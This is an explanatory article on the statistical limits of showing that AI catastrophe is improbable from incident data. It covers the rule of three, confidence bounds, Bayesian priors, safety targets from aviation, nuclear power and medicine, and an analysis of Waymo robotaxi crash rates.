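# Statistical limits of proving a low probability of AI catastrophe from observed incident data

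## What it would mean to prove a catastrophe improbable

Companies, regulators and researchers keep records of the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause, such as crashes of automated vehicles and dangerous medical advice from chatbots. These records contain many small harms and few or no very large ones. They can support the conclusion that very large harm is unlikely, but only if they meet certain conditions, and the amount of use without such harm limits how low a probability they can establish. Much of the method for working out these limits comes from engineers who faced the same problem earlier with aircraft, nuclear reactors and industrial control systems.

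Lawmakers can write a safety rule that requires an outcome instead of a list of methods. According to the think tank Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), such a rule "specifies the measurable outcome that must be met". If the rule limits the probability of a catastrophe, nobody can tell whether a company has complied without measuring whether that probability is above or below the limit.

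### Incidents, exposure and rates

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, as defined by whoever keeps the record. Any crash record would include a robotaxi knocking down a cyclist, but records may differ on whether a robotaxi blocking an ambulance is an incident.

Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred. It is usually measured in miles driven for a robotaxi fleet, and might be measured in conversations for a chatbot or hours of operation for a system that controls a chemical plant. The incident rate is incidents divided by exposure, so a fleet with six injury crashes in three million miles has a rate of two per million miles. The choice of unit matters because one chatbot conversation may be a single question or a day of delegated work with thousands of separate actions. A shift from short conversations to long ones will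 raise the rate per conversation even if the rate per action stays the same.

A catastrophe is a single event or linked series of events that causes harm on the scale of mass deaths, billions of dollars in damage, or worse. For example, an AI system would have contributed to a catastrophe if it had helped a terrorist group make and release a pathogen that killed tens of thousands of people.

### Per use, per system, per year

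A probability of catastrophe has no practical meaning without a denominator. A probability per use is the chance that one conversation, mile or flight hour ends in catastrophe. A probability per system-year is the chance that one system, such as a reactor or an AI system at a power company, causes a catastrophe in a year of operation. A worldwide probability per year is the chance that a catastrophe happens anywhere in a given year. Regulators of machines mostly use the first two measures, while people who argue about AI catastrophe usually mean the third.

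To get from one use to the world, multiply by the amount of use. Suppose that one conversation in ten billion leads to a serious harm, and that people hold a billion conversations a day with AI systems:

10⁻¹⁰ per conversation × 10⁹ conversations per day × 365 days ≈ 37 events per year.

By the same arithmetic, the probability per conversation would have to be below about 3 in 100 trillion to keep the chance of even one such event at 1% a year.

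This conversion works only for harm that a single use can cause. A catastrophe that arises from many systems interacting has no fixed probability per conversation. Its probability has to be estimated per year for the world as a whole, which gives only one observation a year.

At a workshop whose proceedings appeared as the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), Alon Orlitsky, a professor of electrical and computer engineering, argued that it is impossible to predict a yes-or-no event such as nuclear war in the coming year. He cited a debate over the probability of such a war, in which the computing pioneers Martin Hellman and Vinton Cerf could agree only that the risk was too high. He contrasted this with rare events spread across many cases. His group used a formula that I. J. Good and Alan Turing had devised for wartime codebreaking, which estimates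 the chance of events seen seldom or never, and applied it to a database of more than 50,000 terrorist events in some 12,000 cities. He reported that the predictions for cities with few or no attacks tracked the real numbers well.

A person can hold a reasoned degree of belief about nuclear war and act on it, so "impossible" seems too strong. But Orlitsky's contrast is right about estimates based on counting. The formula works for a city without attacks because thousands of other cities supply the data, whereas we have no other worlds to supply data for a world without an AI catastrophe.

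### What a 95% upper bound means

Where there is something to count, the standard way to express the result is an upper confidence bound, the highest rate that the data do not rule out at a stated confidence, here 95%. The data rule out a rate if, at that rate, a record at least as favourable as the real one would occur less than 5% of the time.

Take a system with 1,000 uses and no incident. If its true rate were 0.3% per use, the probability of 1,000 clean uses in a row would be 0.997 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 5%. Any higher rate makes the clean run rarer still, so 0.3% is the upper bound. (A shortcut, the rule of three, gives the same figure as 3 divided by the number of uses.)

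The formula taught in most introductory courses, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails when the record contains no incidents. The estimate and its standard error are then both zero, so the interval shrinks to a point at zero, and 1,000 uses without an incident would appear to prove that the system never fails. The calculation above avoids this problem because it uses the exact probability of the record. It is called the one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval.

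The 95% means that if an analyst computes such bounds for many systems, the true rate will be at or below the bound in at least 95% of cases. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate of a particular system with a clean record is at or below its bound, much less that the system is safe.

A method that is rarely wrong overall can still be wrong about most of the systems with clean records. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 systems with 1,000 uses each. Unknown to the regulator, 990 of them have a defect that causes harm in 0.3% of uses, just above the exact upper bound for a clean record, and 10 have no defect. About 49 of the defective systems pass without an incident by chance, as do all 10 sound ones, so 83% of the 59 systems with clean records are defective. The method is still within its stated error rate, because it is wrong about only 49 of the 1,000 systems, but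 all 49 have clean records. If instead 990 systems are sound and 10 are defective, about 990 end up with clean records, and probably at most one of those is defective. A clean record gives the same bound in both cases. The cases differ in how common defects were before the test, and a single system's record contains no information about that.

The bound is also not an estimate of the true rate. If the upper bound is 0.3%, the true rate may be 0.29% or zero. Whether 0.3% is tolerable depends on the harm and on how many people will use the system.

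Having no evidence of high risk is different from having evidence of low risk. Suppose two chatbots have no serious harms on record, one after 100 conversations and the other after 10 million, and the relevant limit is one serious harm per million conversations. The upper bounds on their rates of harm are about 3% and about 3 in 10 million. The longer record is evidence of low risk because its whole range of plausible rates lies under the limit. The shorter record can't establish whether the rate is above or below the limit. A chatbot that did serious harm in one conversation out of fifty would still get through 100 conversations without incident about 13% of the time, and a nearly harmless chatbot would do so far more often. A company would therefore be wrong to cite the shorter record as proof of safety, and a critic would be wrong to cite it as a sign of danger. To show that the rate is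 above the limit, the critic would need a lower confidence bound above it, and with no incidents the lower bound is zero.

### Four assumptions behind every count

Any inference from an incident count assumes that all incidents are recorded, the trials are independent, the rate is stable, and the counted events represent the harm that matters.

If a chatbot gives someone fatal advice and nobody traces the death back to the conversation, the death doesn't appear in the incident data. The upper bound calculated from that data is then too low, and the calculation can't reveal the error because the number of incidents is an input it doesn't check.

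Uses are independent if, once the underlying rate is known, the outcome of one does not help predict the outcome of another. A million conversations with one model may be far from independent. If they all share a flaw that a single unusual event would trigger, they amount to far fewer than a million separate tests of that flaw. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) warns that independence may not exist in practice and asks for separate studies of causes that could make several systems fail at once, including fire, bird strikes and maintenance errors.

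A past record can be used to estimate future risk only if the underlying rate is stable, a condition statisticians call stationarity. But developers often replace AI models, and users find new uses for them. A participant in the National Academies workshop observed that real systems keep evolving, so analysts must repeat their calculations as the underlying estimates change. Repeating the calculations helps once a change has shown up in the data, but it doesn't protect against the first catastrophe that the change makes possible.

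The hardest assumption to check is that the recorded incidents are good evidence about the likelihood of a catastrophe. Minor crashes are useful evidence about fatal crashes to the extent that they share causes. A catastrophe might happen in a way that no recorded incident did, and then even an accurate incident count would not measure its probability.

These failures bias the estimated incident rate in different directions. Missing reports make a system look safer than it is. The record overstates the current rate if the developer has repaired the cause of each incident, or if the record-keeper logs every event at which an AI system was merely present.

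### How small a probability other industries ask for

Some industries set numerical limits on how likely a failure may be. Under FAA guidance for large civil aircraft, each catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour. "Catastrophic" here covers failures that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, so the threshold is lower than in debates about AI.

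IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with "target failure measures". For systems in continuous use, each level is ten times stricter than the one below. According to *Control systems*, guidance from the British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, the standard does not allow a designer to claim fewer than 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, even at the top level, SIL 4. The guidance typically assumes that a human operator who has to respond to an alarm will fail once in ten demands, or once in a hundred at best.

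The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) gives guideline values for damage to a reactor's core and for a "large early release", in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes before emergency measures can protect people nearby.

| Field | Event | Target or limit | Exposure per expected event at that rate | Source |
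|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large civil aircraft | One catastrophic failure condition | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour | 1 billion flight hours | FAA |
| Electronic safety systems, SIL 4, continuous use | Dangerous failure | No claim below 10⁻⁹ per hour | 1 billion hours (about 114,000 years) | HSE |
| Nuclear reactors | Core damage | 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year | 10,000 reactor-years | NRC |
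| Nuclear reactors | Large early release | 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year | 100,000 reactor-years | NRC |

A core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, spread over the hours of a year, is about 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is laxer than the aircraft figure by a factor of roughly eleven. Comparing the two figures without converting the units would make that factor appear to be 100,000.

The aircraft figure comes from the certification of Concorde. The British authorities wanted the total probability of all catastrophic failures to stay within 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, so they divided by a hundred to get a limit of 10⁻⁹ for each. For a type with 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours, this limit allows 0.06 expected occurrences of any one failure condition over the life of the fleet. That fits the verbal definition of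 "extremely improbable", a failure that nobody anticipates in the total operational life of all aircraft of the type. If a hundred conditions were all at the limit, the fleet would have six expected catastrophic failures, and the FAA cautions that its values are not accident-rate goals.

The nuclear figures started from the NRC's 1986 policy statement on safety goals, which set the acceptable risk from a plant at 0.1% of the other risks that people face. The NRC uses core damage as a stand-in for cancer deaths and large early release as a stand-in for deaths from acute exposure. The policy statement set no number for core damage. According to NRC (1997), one commissioner suggested adding such a goal in separate views attached to the statement and implied 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, and an advisory committee proposed the same figure as a subsidiary objective in May 1987.

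Engineers mostly support probabilities this small by analysis, because observing enough failures to estimate them directly would take too long. If two independent components each fail in a given hour with probability 3 in 100,000, both fail in the same hour with probability 9 in 10 billion. Testing can establish the rate for each component, but multiplying the rates is valid only if the components really are independent. Regulators do not treat such a calculation as proof. The FAA considers a calculation on its own generally insufficient, and it will not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ if relevant experience indicates that the failure can happen. The NRC calls its own core damage boundaries indicative and warns of "completeness uncertainty", the risk from whatever an analysis leaves out, such as the influence of a plant's organisational performance, which analysts have no method to calculate explicitly.

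## What a record with no catastrophe shows: the rule of three

If a large number n of independent trials pass with no event, the 95% upper bound on the event's probability per trial is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which gave the upper bound of 0.3% after 1,000 uses without an incident.

### Deriving the rule

Call the event's probability in a single trial p. A trial then passes without the event with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p that gives such a clean run a probability of exactly 5%:

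(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the nth root of both sides gives the exact answer, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The 3 appears if we take natural logarithms instead:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. At p = 0.01, for example, it is −0.01005. Replacing ln(1 − p) with −p gives n × p ≈ 2.996, or p ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three always gives a slightly higher bound than the exact formula, so it is conservative. The difference is negligible after 1,000 trials without an event. After 30, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%. Medical authors usually advise against using the rule for fewer than 30 trials.

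A different confidence level changes only the 3 in 3/n. If α is the accepted chance of error, the bound is −ln(α)/n. At 99% confidence this is about 4.6/n, so showing the same rate takes about 50% more exposure than at 95%. At 90% the bound falls to 2.3/n, the version used in *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a service for estimating how many database records match a search. Statistical software often reports two-sided 95% intervals, which leave only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end. When the count is zero, such an interval really gives 97.5% confidence, according to GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*. Its upper limit is about 3.7/n.

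The same reasoning applies to records that contain events. When trials are many and events rare, the number of events follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number m (the rate multiplied by the exposure). The probability of no events is e⁻ᵐ, and the probability of at most one is e⁻ᵐ(1 + m). Setting the second expression equal to 0.05 gives m = 4.74, so after one event the upper bound on the rate is 4.74 divided by the exposure. After two events it is 6.30 divided by the exposure, and after three, 7.75. A company that needed three million miles without an event to show a certain rate will need 4.74 million if one event occurs.

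A system that meets a safety target can easily fail a test of whether it does. Showing that an event's probability is below 1% takes 299 trials without the event. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) puts the chance of completing them at only about 22% when the true probability is 0.5%, half the threshold. This chance is the test's statistical power, the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. By the same formula, a system needs a true rate of about a sixtieth of the threshold to have a 95% chance of passing, so failing the test is weak evidence that a system is dangerous.

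The bound also applies only to an event the analyst chose in advance. Suppose a record could contain 100 independent kinds of harm, each with a probability just above 3/n. About five of them will be missing from the record by chance. An analyst who picks out the missing kinds and claims a bound of 3/n for each will be wrong about all of them. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, discuss a corrected bound that holds for all the unseen kinds at once. For M possible kinds and a confidence level of 1 − α, it is ln(M/α)/n, or 7.6/n for 100 kinds at 95% confidence. They also prove that if the number of kinds has no limit, no useful bound fixed before seeing the data can hold in every case. An analyst can avoid the correction by treating a catastrophe of any kind as the single event to count.

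### How medicine uses it

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made the rule famous by explaining it to doctors in a 1983 paper, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule further back in the medical literature, to 1975, and describes its origin as unknown.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, retell an example from the 1983 paper. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent (a substance that makes organs show up on scans) that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has the reaction. The rule gives an upper bound on the new agent's risk of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. The new agent may still be safer, but 167 patients given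 the old agent would also have no serious reactions about 78% of the time, so the clean record gives little reason to switch.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave the same warning to surgeons who were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, from the new keyhole operations.

Drug trials routinely run into this limit. For long-term drugs that treat conditions that are not life-threatening, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) generally recommends that 1,500 people receive the drug before approval. If none of them has a particular side effect, the upper bound on its frequency is 1 in 500. A side effect slightly rarer than that would still affect almost 2,000 people in a million. The guidance calls for only 100 people to take the drug for a full year, so the bound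 for a harm that takes a year to appear is about 3%. The FDA expects some risks to become apparent only after approval, when tens of thousands or millions of patients use the drug.

Researchers also use the rule when planning a study, to judge what it could show. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, was designed to include 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver problems, the study could have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases, so they added comparison groups to help distinguish the drug's effects from problems that would have happened anyway.

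The bound is misleading when people treat it as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that regulatory guidance favours using the rule to assign a frequency to side effects first discovered after a drug goes on sale, and warns that this can make some of them look more common than they are. European Commission guidelines for drug information call a side effect "uncommon" if it affects between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 patients, and "very rare" if it affects fewer than 1 in 10,000. If a side effect is absent from a trial of 1,500 people, the rule gives a bound of 1 in 500, so the side effect would be classed as uncommon even if it affects only one patient in 100,000. Classing it as very rare would require more than 30,000 patients, none of whom had the side effect.

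Several people have therefore looked for a best estimate to put beside the bound. The engineer Raymond Freeman found 13 ways to assign a frequency to a disaster that has not happened, in an article summarised by Stratigery's blog post *What To Do When Nothing Has Happened*. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose an estimate of 0.4/n. In one of their examples, a national audit puts avoidable deaths from sepsis at 1 in 100 cases, and a hospital changes its procedures and has no avoidable death in its next 50 cases. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 6% on the risk, while their formula gives an estimate of 0.8%, which they take as a sign that the change reduced the risk. That conclusion is too strong, because a hospital at the national rate that had changed nothing would have no avoidable death in 50 cases about 60% of the time, and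 the formula would give the same 0.8%.

A supposedly cautious upper bound can also make a danger look smaller, when a higher rate is the less worrying one. Winkler and colleagues give an example from one of their own families, in which a newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. The test had correctly come back negative for about 13,000 healthy babies before her. Using the upper bound as the test's false-positive rate put the chance that she had the disorder at about 2%, compared with about 5% using their best estimate of the rate.

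### Four years without a catastrophe

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the wide use of AI chatbots is almost four years old. Treat this as four full years and assume that AI has caused no catastrophe in that time. If each year is one trial for the world as a whole, then n = 4, and the exact formula gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53.

The record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a 53% chance of catastrophe every year.

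The shortcut gives 3/4, or 75%, because it assumes that p is small. But 0.75 is the upper bound on the expected number of catastrophes per year. If catastrophes arrive at random at that average rate, some years will have two or more, and the chance of at least one in a given year is again 53%.

Lower probabilities take far longer to establish.

| Yearly probability to rule out | Catastrophe-free years needed |
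|---|---|
| 53% | 4 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 |

The last row matches the NRC's guideline value for core damage, but the nuclear industry can add up operating years across hundreds of reactors. AI systems and their uses would also have to stay similar for all 30,000 years.

None of this is evidence that the risk is anywhere near 53%. If one person puts the yearly probability of catastrophe at 10% and another puts it at 1%, four years without a catastrophe had a 66% chance of happening under the first estimate and a 96% chance under the second. Someone who began with equal confidence in each estimate should now favour the second by about 59% to 41%. The same four years barely help to distinguish 1% from 0.01%, because a clean record was likely under either estimate. Most of the disagreement about AI catastrophe has to rest on other evidence.

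### Counting conversations instead of years

One reply is that we should count conversations with AI systems instead of years, because each conversation was an opportunity for something to go wrong. At a billion conversations a day, four years contain about 1.5 trillion, and the rule of three then puts the probability of catastrophe below about 2 in a trillion per conversation.

That is a tiny number, but the world will go on having conversations. Over the next 1.5 trillion, a rate at the upper bound produces

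n × 3/n = 3 expected catastrophes,

and a 95% chance of at least one. Over the next year alone, with a quarter as many conversations, it produces 0.75 expected catastrophes and a 53% chance of at least one, exactly the figures that came from counting years. Dividing the record into smaller units lowers the bound per unit and raises the number of units in the future by the same factor. What matters is how long the future period is compared with the past one. The same arithmetic applies to miles driven by automated vehicles.

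Counting conversations makes the conclusion weaker if use is growing. If the daily number doubled, the next two years would contain as many conversations as the last four, and the bound would allow three catastrophes in those two years.

A large count of past conversations without a catastrophe helps someone whose own future use is small. A hospital that plans 100,000 conversations can conclude from the worldwide record that the chance that any of them sets off a catastrophe is below about 2 in 10 million. This reasoning doesn't work for the world as a whole, because its future use is not small. The hospital's conclusion holds only if its conversations resemble everyone else's, past conversations were independent, and a single conversation can cause the catastrophe.

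### The chance of another clean period

Bayesian statistics gives the probability that the next period will be clean, which a confidence bound does not. It requires a prior, which is a set of weights on the possible values of p chosen before anyone looks at the record. Each value then gains or loses weight according to how probable it made the record. For a clean record of n trials, this means multiplying the weight on each p by (1 − p)ⁿ.

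In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave every value of p between 0 and 1 the same weight. From this he derived the rule of succession: after n trials with s events, the probability of an event in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Four clean years give 1/6, or about 17%, for the fifth. To get the chance of a further clean run as long as the first, average (1 − p)ⁿ over the updated weights:

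∫(1 − p)²ⁿ dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(2n + 1)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The result is 5/9 for four years and approaches 1/2 as n grows, whatever the unit.

Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise. Taking history to be 5,000 years long, he got odds of more than 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. The same method gives only an even chance that it will rise every day for the next 5,000 years. Laplace added that the odds would be far higher for someone who understood what governs the days and seasons.

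Another common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to values of p near 0 and near 1. Under this prior, after a long clean run, the chance of another of the same length is the square root of 1/2, or about 0.71. For the four-year record, the two priors compare as follows.

| Prior | Chance of catastrophe in year five | 95% upper value for the yearly probability | Chance of four more clean years |
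|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace (uniform) | 17% | 45% | 56% |
| Jeffreys | 10% | 36% | 72% |

Statisticians introduced both priors to add as little opinion as possible, yet one gives a probability of catastrophe next year more than one and a half times the other's. The choice of prior would hardly matter if the record contained many events, but it matters a great deal here because a clean record is almost equally likely under any value of p far below 1/n. The probability of a clean run is about 90% if p is a tenth of 1/n and 99.9% if p is a thousandth of 1/n. The data therefore barely change the relative weights the prior gives to these values, and those weights carry through to the answer.

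Winkler and colleagues showed how much the result can depend on the prior. They applied a family of symmetric priors, which includes Laplace's and Jeffreys's, to the 167 patients who had received the new contrast agent. The 95% upper value ranged from 1.8% down to arbitrarily close to zero, depending on the prior. They also objected that such priors put half their weight on probabilities above 50%, which nobody would believe of a contrast agent. The same objection applies to AI, since either Laplace's or Jeffreys's prior would have implied an even chance of catastrophe in the first year of use.

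They recommend a prior based on existing knowledge. They set the new agent's average risk equal to the old agent's, 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the true risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients with no adverse event, their estimate fell to 0.022%, with a 95% upper bound of 0.11%, far below the 1.8% from the rule of three. On these assumptions, the chance that another 167 patients would have no adverse event is about 97%, compared with 50% under Laplace's prior.

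The advice is sound, but the result depends mostly on the shape of the prior. The clean record cuts the estimated risk to a seventh, even though the old agent would have produced the same record 78% of the time. This is because, under the chosen prior, the new agent is probably almost harmless but has a small chance of being much worse than the old one, and the clean record mostly rules out the second possibility. A doctor who was almost certain that the new agent was about as risky as the old one would barely change their estimate.

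Radiologists assessing a new contrast agent could start from the measured risk of an older one. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI catastrophe, so a prior has to come from other evidence, such as how developers design and test the systems.

### High rates and near-impossibility

A clean record rules out high rates quickly. Thirty independent trials without an event are enough to reject a probability of 10% per trial, and 300 are enough to reject 1%. A small team could refute the claim that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of a hundred by spending a few days checking a few hundred representative conversations and finding no dangerous advice. The four-year record also counts against the most pessimistic forecasts. If the probability of catastrophe had been 90% a year since 2022, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been 1 in 10,000. Each further tenfold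 reduction in the upper bound on the rate requires ten times as much exposure.

A single event, however, can overturn a claim that catastrophe is nearly impossible. Suppose a company puts the yearly probability at one in a million, and a catastrophe happens within four years. If the company was right, the chance of that was about 4 in a million. The 95% lower confidence bound, based on one catastrophic year in four, is about 1.3% a year, more than 10,000 times the company's figure. Showing with the same confidence that the probability was below 1.3% would have taken about 234 years without a catastrophe.

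## Automated vehicles and the billions-of-miles argument

Robotaxis probably have a more complete safety record than any other AI system in public use. Their operators must report crashes to the US government, the largest operator publishes how far its cars drive, and police records show how often human drivers crash on the same streets. In 2016 two researchers calculated that no practical amount of test driving could show whether such cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Robotaxis have since driven enough miles to settle the comparison for serious injuries, but not yet for deaths.

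### How many miles would be enough

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the policy research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US traffic death rate as their benchmark. That year, 32,719 people died in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Google's automated cars, the forerunners of today's Waymo fleet, had covered about 1.3 million miles by the time of the report.

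Their first calculation assumes that the automated cars kill nobody. The necessary distance then follows from the exact form of the rule of three, with miles as the trials:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years.

A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 95% chance of killing someone within that distance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also asked how far the cars would have to drive to pin down their death rate to within 20%. After x deaths, the usual 95% interval extends 1.96√x deaths to either side, or 1.96/√x as a share of the count. Setting that share to 0.2 gives x = (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, and at the human rate 96 deaths take

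n = 96 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 8.8 billion miles.

The third calculation asks what it would take to show that the cars are better than human drivers, supposing that their true death rate λ is 20% below the human rate H. The upper confidence bound on their rate has to fall below H, which gives

n = λ × (1.645 ÷ (H − λ))² ≈ 5 billion miles.

Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the automated cars about 43. The upper bound on a count of 43 is 43 + 1.645√43, which is also about 54. An average result therefore only just matches the human figure, and the safer fleet would fail the test half the time by chance. Raising its chance of passing (the statistical power) to 80% means adding 0.842 to the 1.645, which increases the required distance to about 11 billion miles, or 518 years of driving for the test fleet.

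More frequent outcomes need far less driving.

| What the miles should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no event | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

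Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale. They considered even these distances optimistic, because they had treated the death rate for human drivers as fixed and exactly known. That rate had fallen from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles since 1994.

The estimate runs to billions of miles because it assumes a 20% improvement. Demonstrating a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would need only about 580 million miles for an 87% chance of passing an exact test, which allows two deaths at that distance. The formula above would give 177 million miles, which is less than even a record with no deaths requires. It relies on an approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend only for counts above 30. Driving hundreds of millions of miles is impractical for 100 test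 cars but feasible for a taxi company with thousands of cars and paying passengers.

### What Waymo's count shows

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. On its Safety Impact web page, Waymo reported 170.7 million driverless miles through December 2025. Six months later it reported 271.3 million, which was still the latest figure in late November 2026.

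The hub's most severe category is crashes in which anyone, inside or outside the Waymo car, died or was seriously injured, including crashes that were entirely someone else's fault. Human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 58 such crashes. Waymo's cars were in 3, or 95% fewer.

The exact two-sided 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. A few cases may be missing, because Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" until it has the police report. But even 45 crashes would have been significantly fewer than 58, so more than 40 serious crashes would have to be missing for the difference to lose statistical significance.

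The figures for single cities are much less certain. The last column below gives the smallest reduction compatible with the data, based on the same one-sided bounds as the rule of three. The crash counts are calculated from the hub's rates and percentages.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Serious or fatal crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Smallest reduction at 95% confidence |
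|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 33 | 2 | 81% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 | 50% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | 70% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 16% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | None |
| All | 271.3 | 58 | 3 | 87% |

The hub lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for each of Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of driving the same 8.6 million miles without a serious crash.

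The count of 3 will probably rise. *Multiple people injured in collision involving Waymo near downtown Los Angeles* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that a July 2026 collision sent at least two people to hospital. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports that a November crash left one person with life-threatening injuries. The Phoenix crash involved two Waymo cars, and the hub counts crashed vehicles, so it could add two to the total. Even a count of 5 would leave a reduction of at least 80%.

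### Why counting worked

Serious crashes happen often enough to be counted. Human drivers in these areas have one about every 5 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week. At the human rate, its fleet would have a serious crash every eight or nine days.

The difference is also very large. If Waymo's true rate had been only 20% below the human rate, its cars would have had about 46 serious crashes, and the comparison would have been inconclusive slightly more than half the time.

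When Waymo's crash rate is compared with that of human drivers, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the group with fewer miles. Waymo correctly makes this point in response to the objection that a few hundred million miles are very few compared with the trillions Americans drive each year. Its researchers tested the point on an earlier record of 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles. The interval around the estimated reduction in crashes hardly changed once the human data exceeded 100 million miles.

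Waymo's researchers base the human benchmark on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where its cars operate, and they weight each part of a county by how much the cars drive there. The benchmark depends heavily on location, since human drivers have 0.39 serious crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. Applying the Phoenix rate everywhere would still predict 27 serious crashes, so the choice of benchmark changes the size of the reduction but not its direction. The researchers raise the human rate for injury crashes of any severity to allow for unreported ones, but they do not adjust the rate for serious injuries.

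The benchmark and the Waymo data compared with it both exclude freeways, so the 95% reduction is no evidence about how safe the cars are on freeways. According to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*, California has since banned the company's driverless taxis from freeways after a string of incidents, and Waymo has suspended freeway driving everywhere.

### An independent count

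Waymo chose the benchmark and made the comparison itself, although its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers, did its own analysis with a different method.

Robotaxi crashes were hard to compare with human ones because robotaxi companies had to tell the federal regulator about almost any contact, however trivial, while human drivers report only some of their crashes to the police. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. After merging duplicates, they had 977 incidents. They dropped those that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as running over small debris. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person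 would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 159, or 22%.

Driverless Waymo cars accounted for 64 of the 159, in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years. The reduction was 68%, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%, and it was 81% for crashes with injuries.

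The result depends on the filtering. Driverless Waymo cars had 372 of the 736 incidents, and counting all of them would have given a rate of 7.4 per million miles, over 80% higher than the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the researchers marked as a clear yes would have given a rate 88% lower than the human one. They also included the "maybe" cases, which raises Waymo's rate. When they checked their judgements against signs of police involvement, they found such signs in 68% of the cases they had marked yes and 16% of those they had marked no. The filter looks reasonable, but comparing unfiltered robotaxi crashes from the federal database with police statistics will give the wrong answer.

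Austin was the exception, with a Waymo crash rate 3% above the human rate. That figure is based on only two crashes, so the interval for the true rate is wide, from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

Teoh and colleagues also found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not the car is occupied, and that airbag crashes and injury crashes both fell by 82%. This answers most of the objection, but it doesn't measure how much of the reduction in injuries comes from empty seats.

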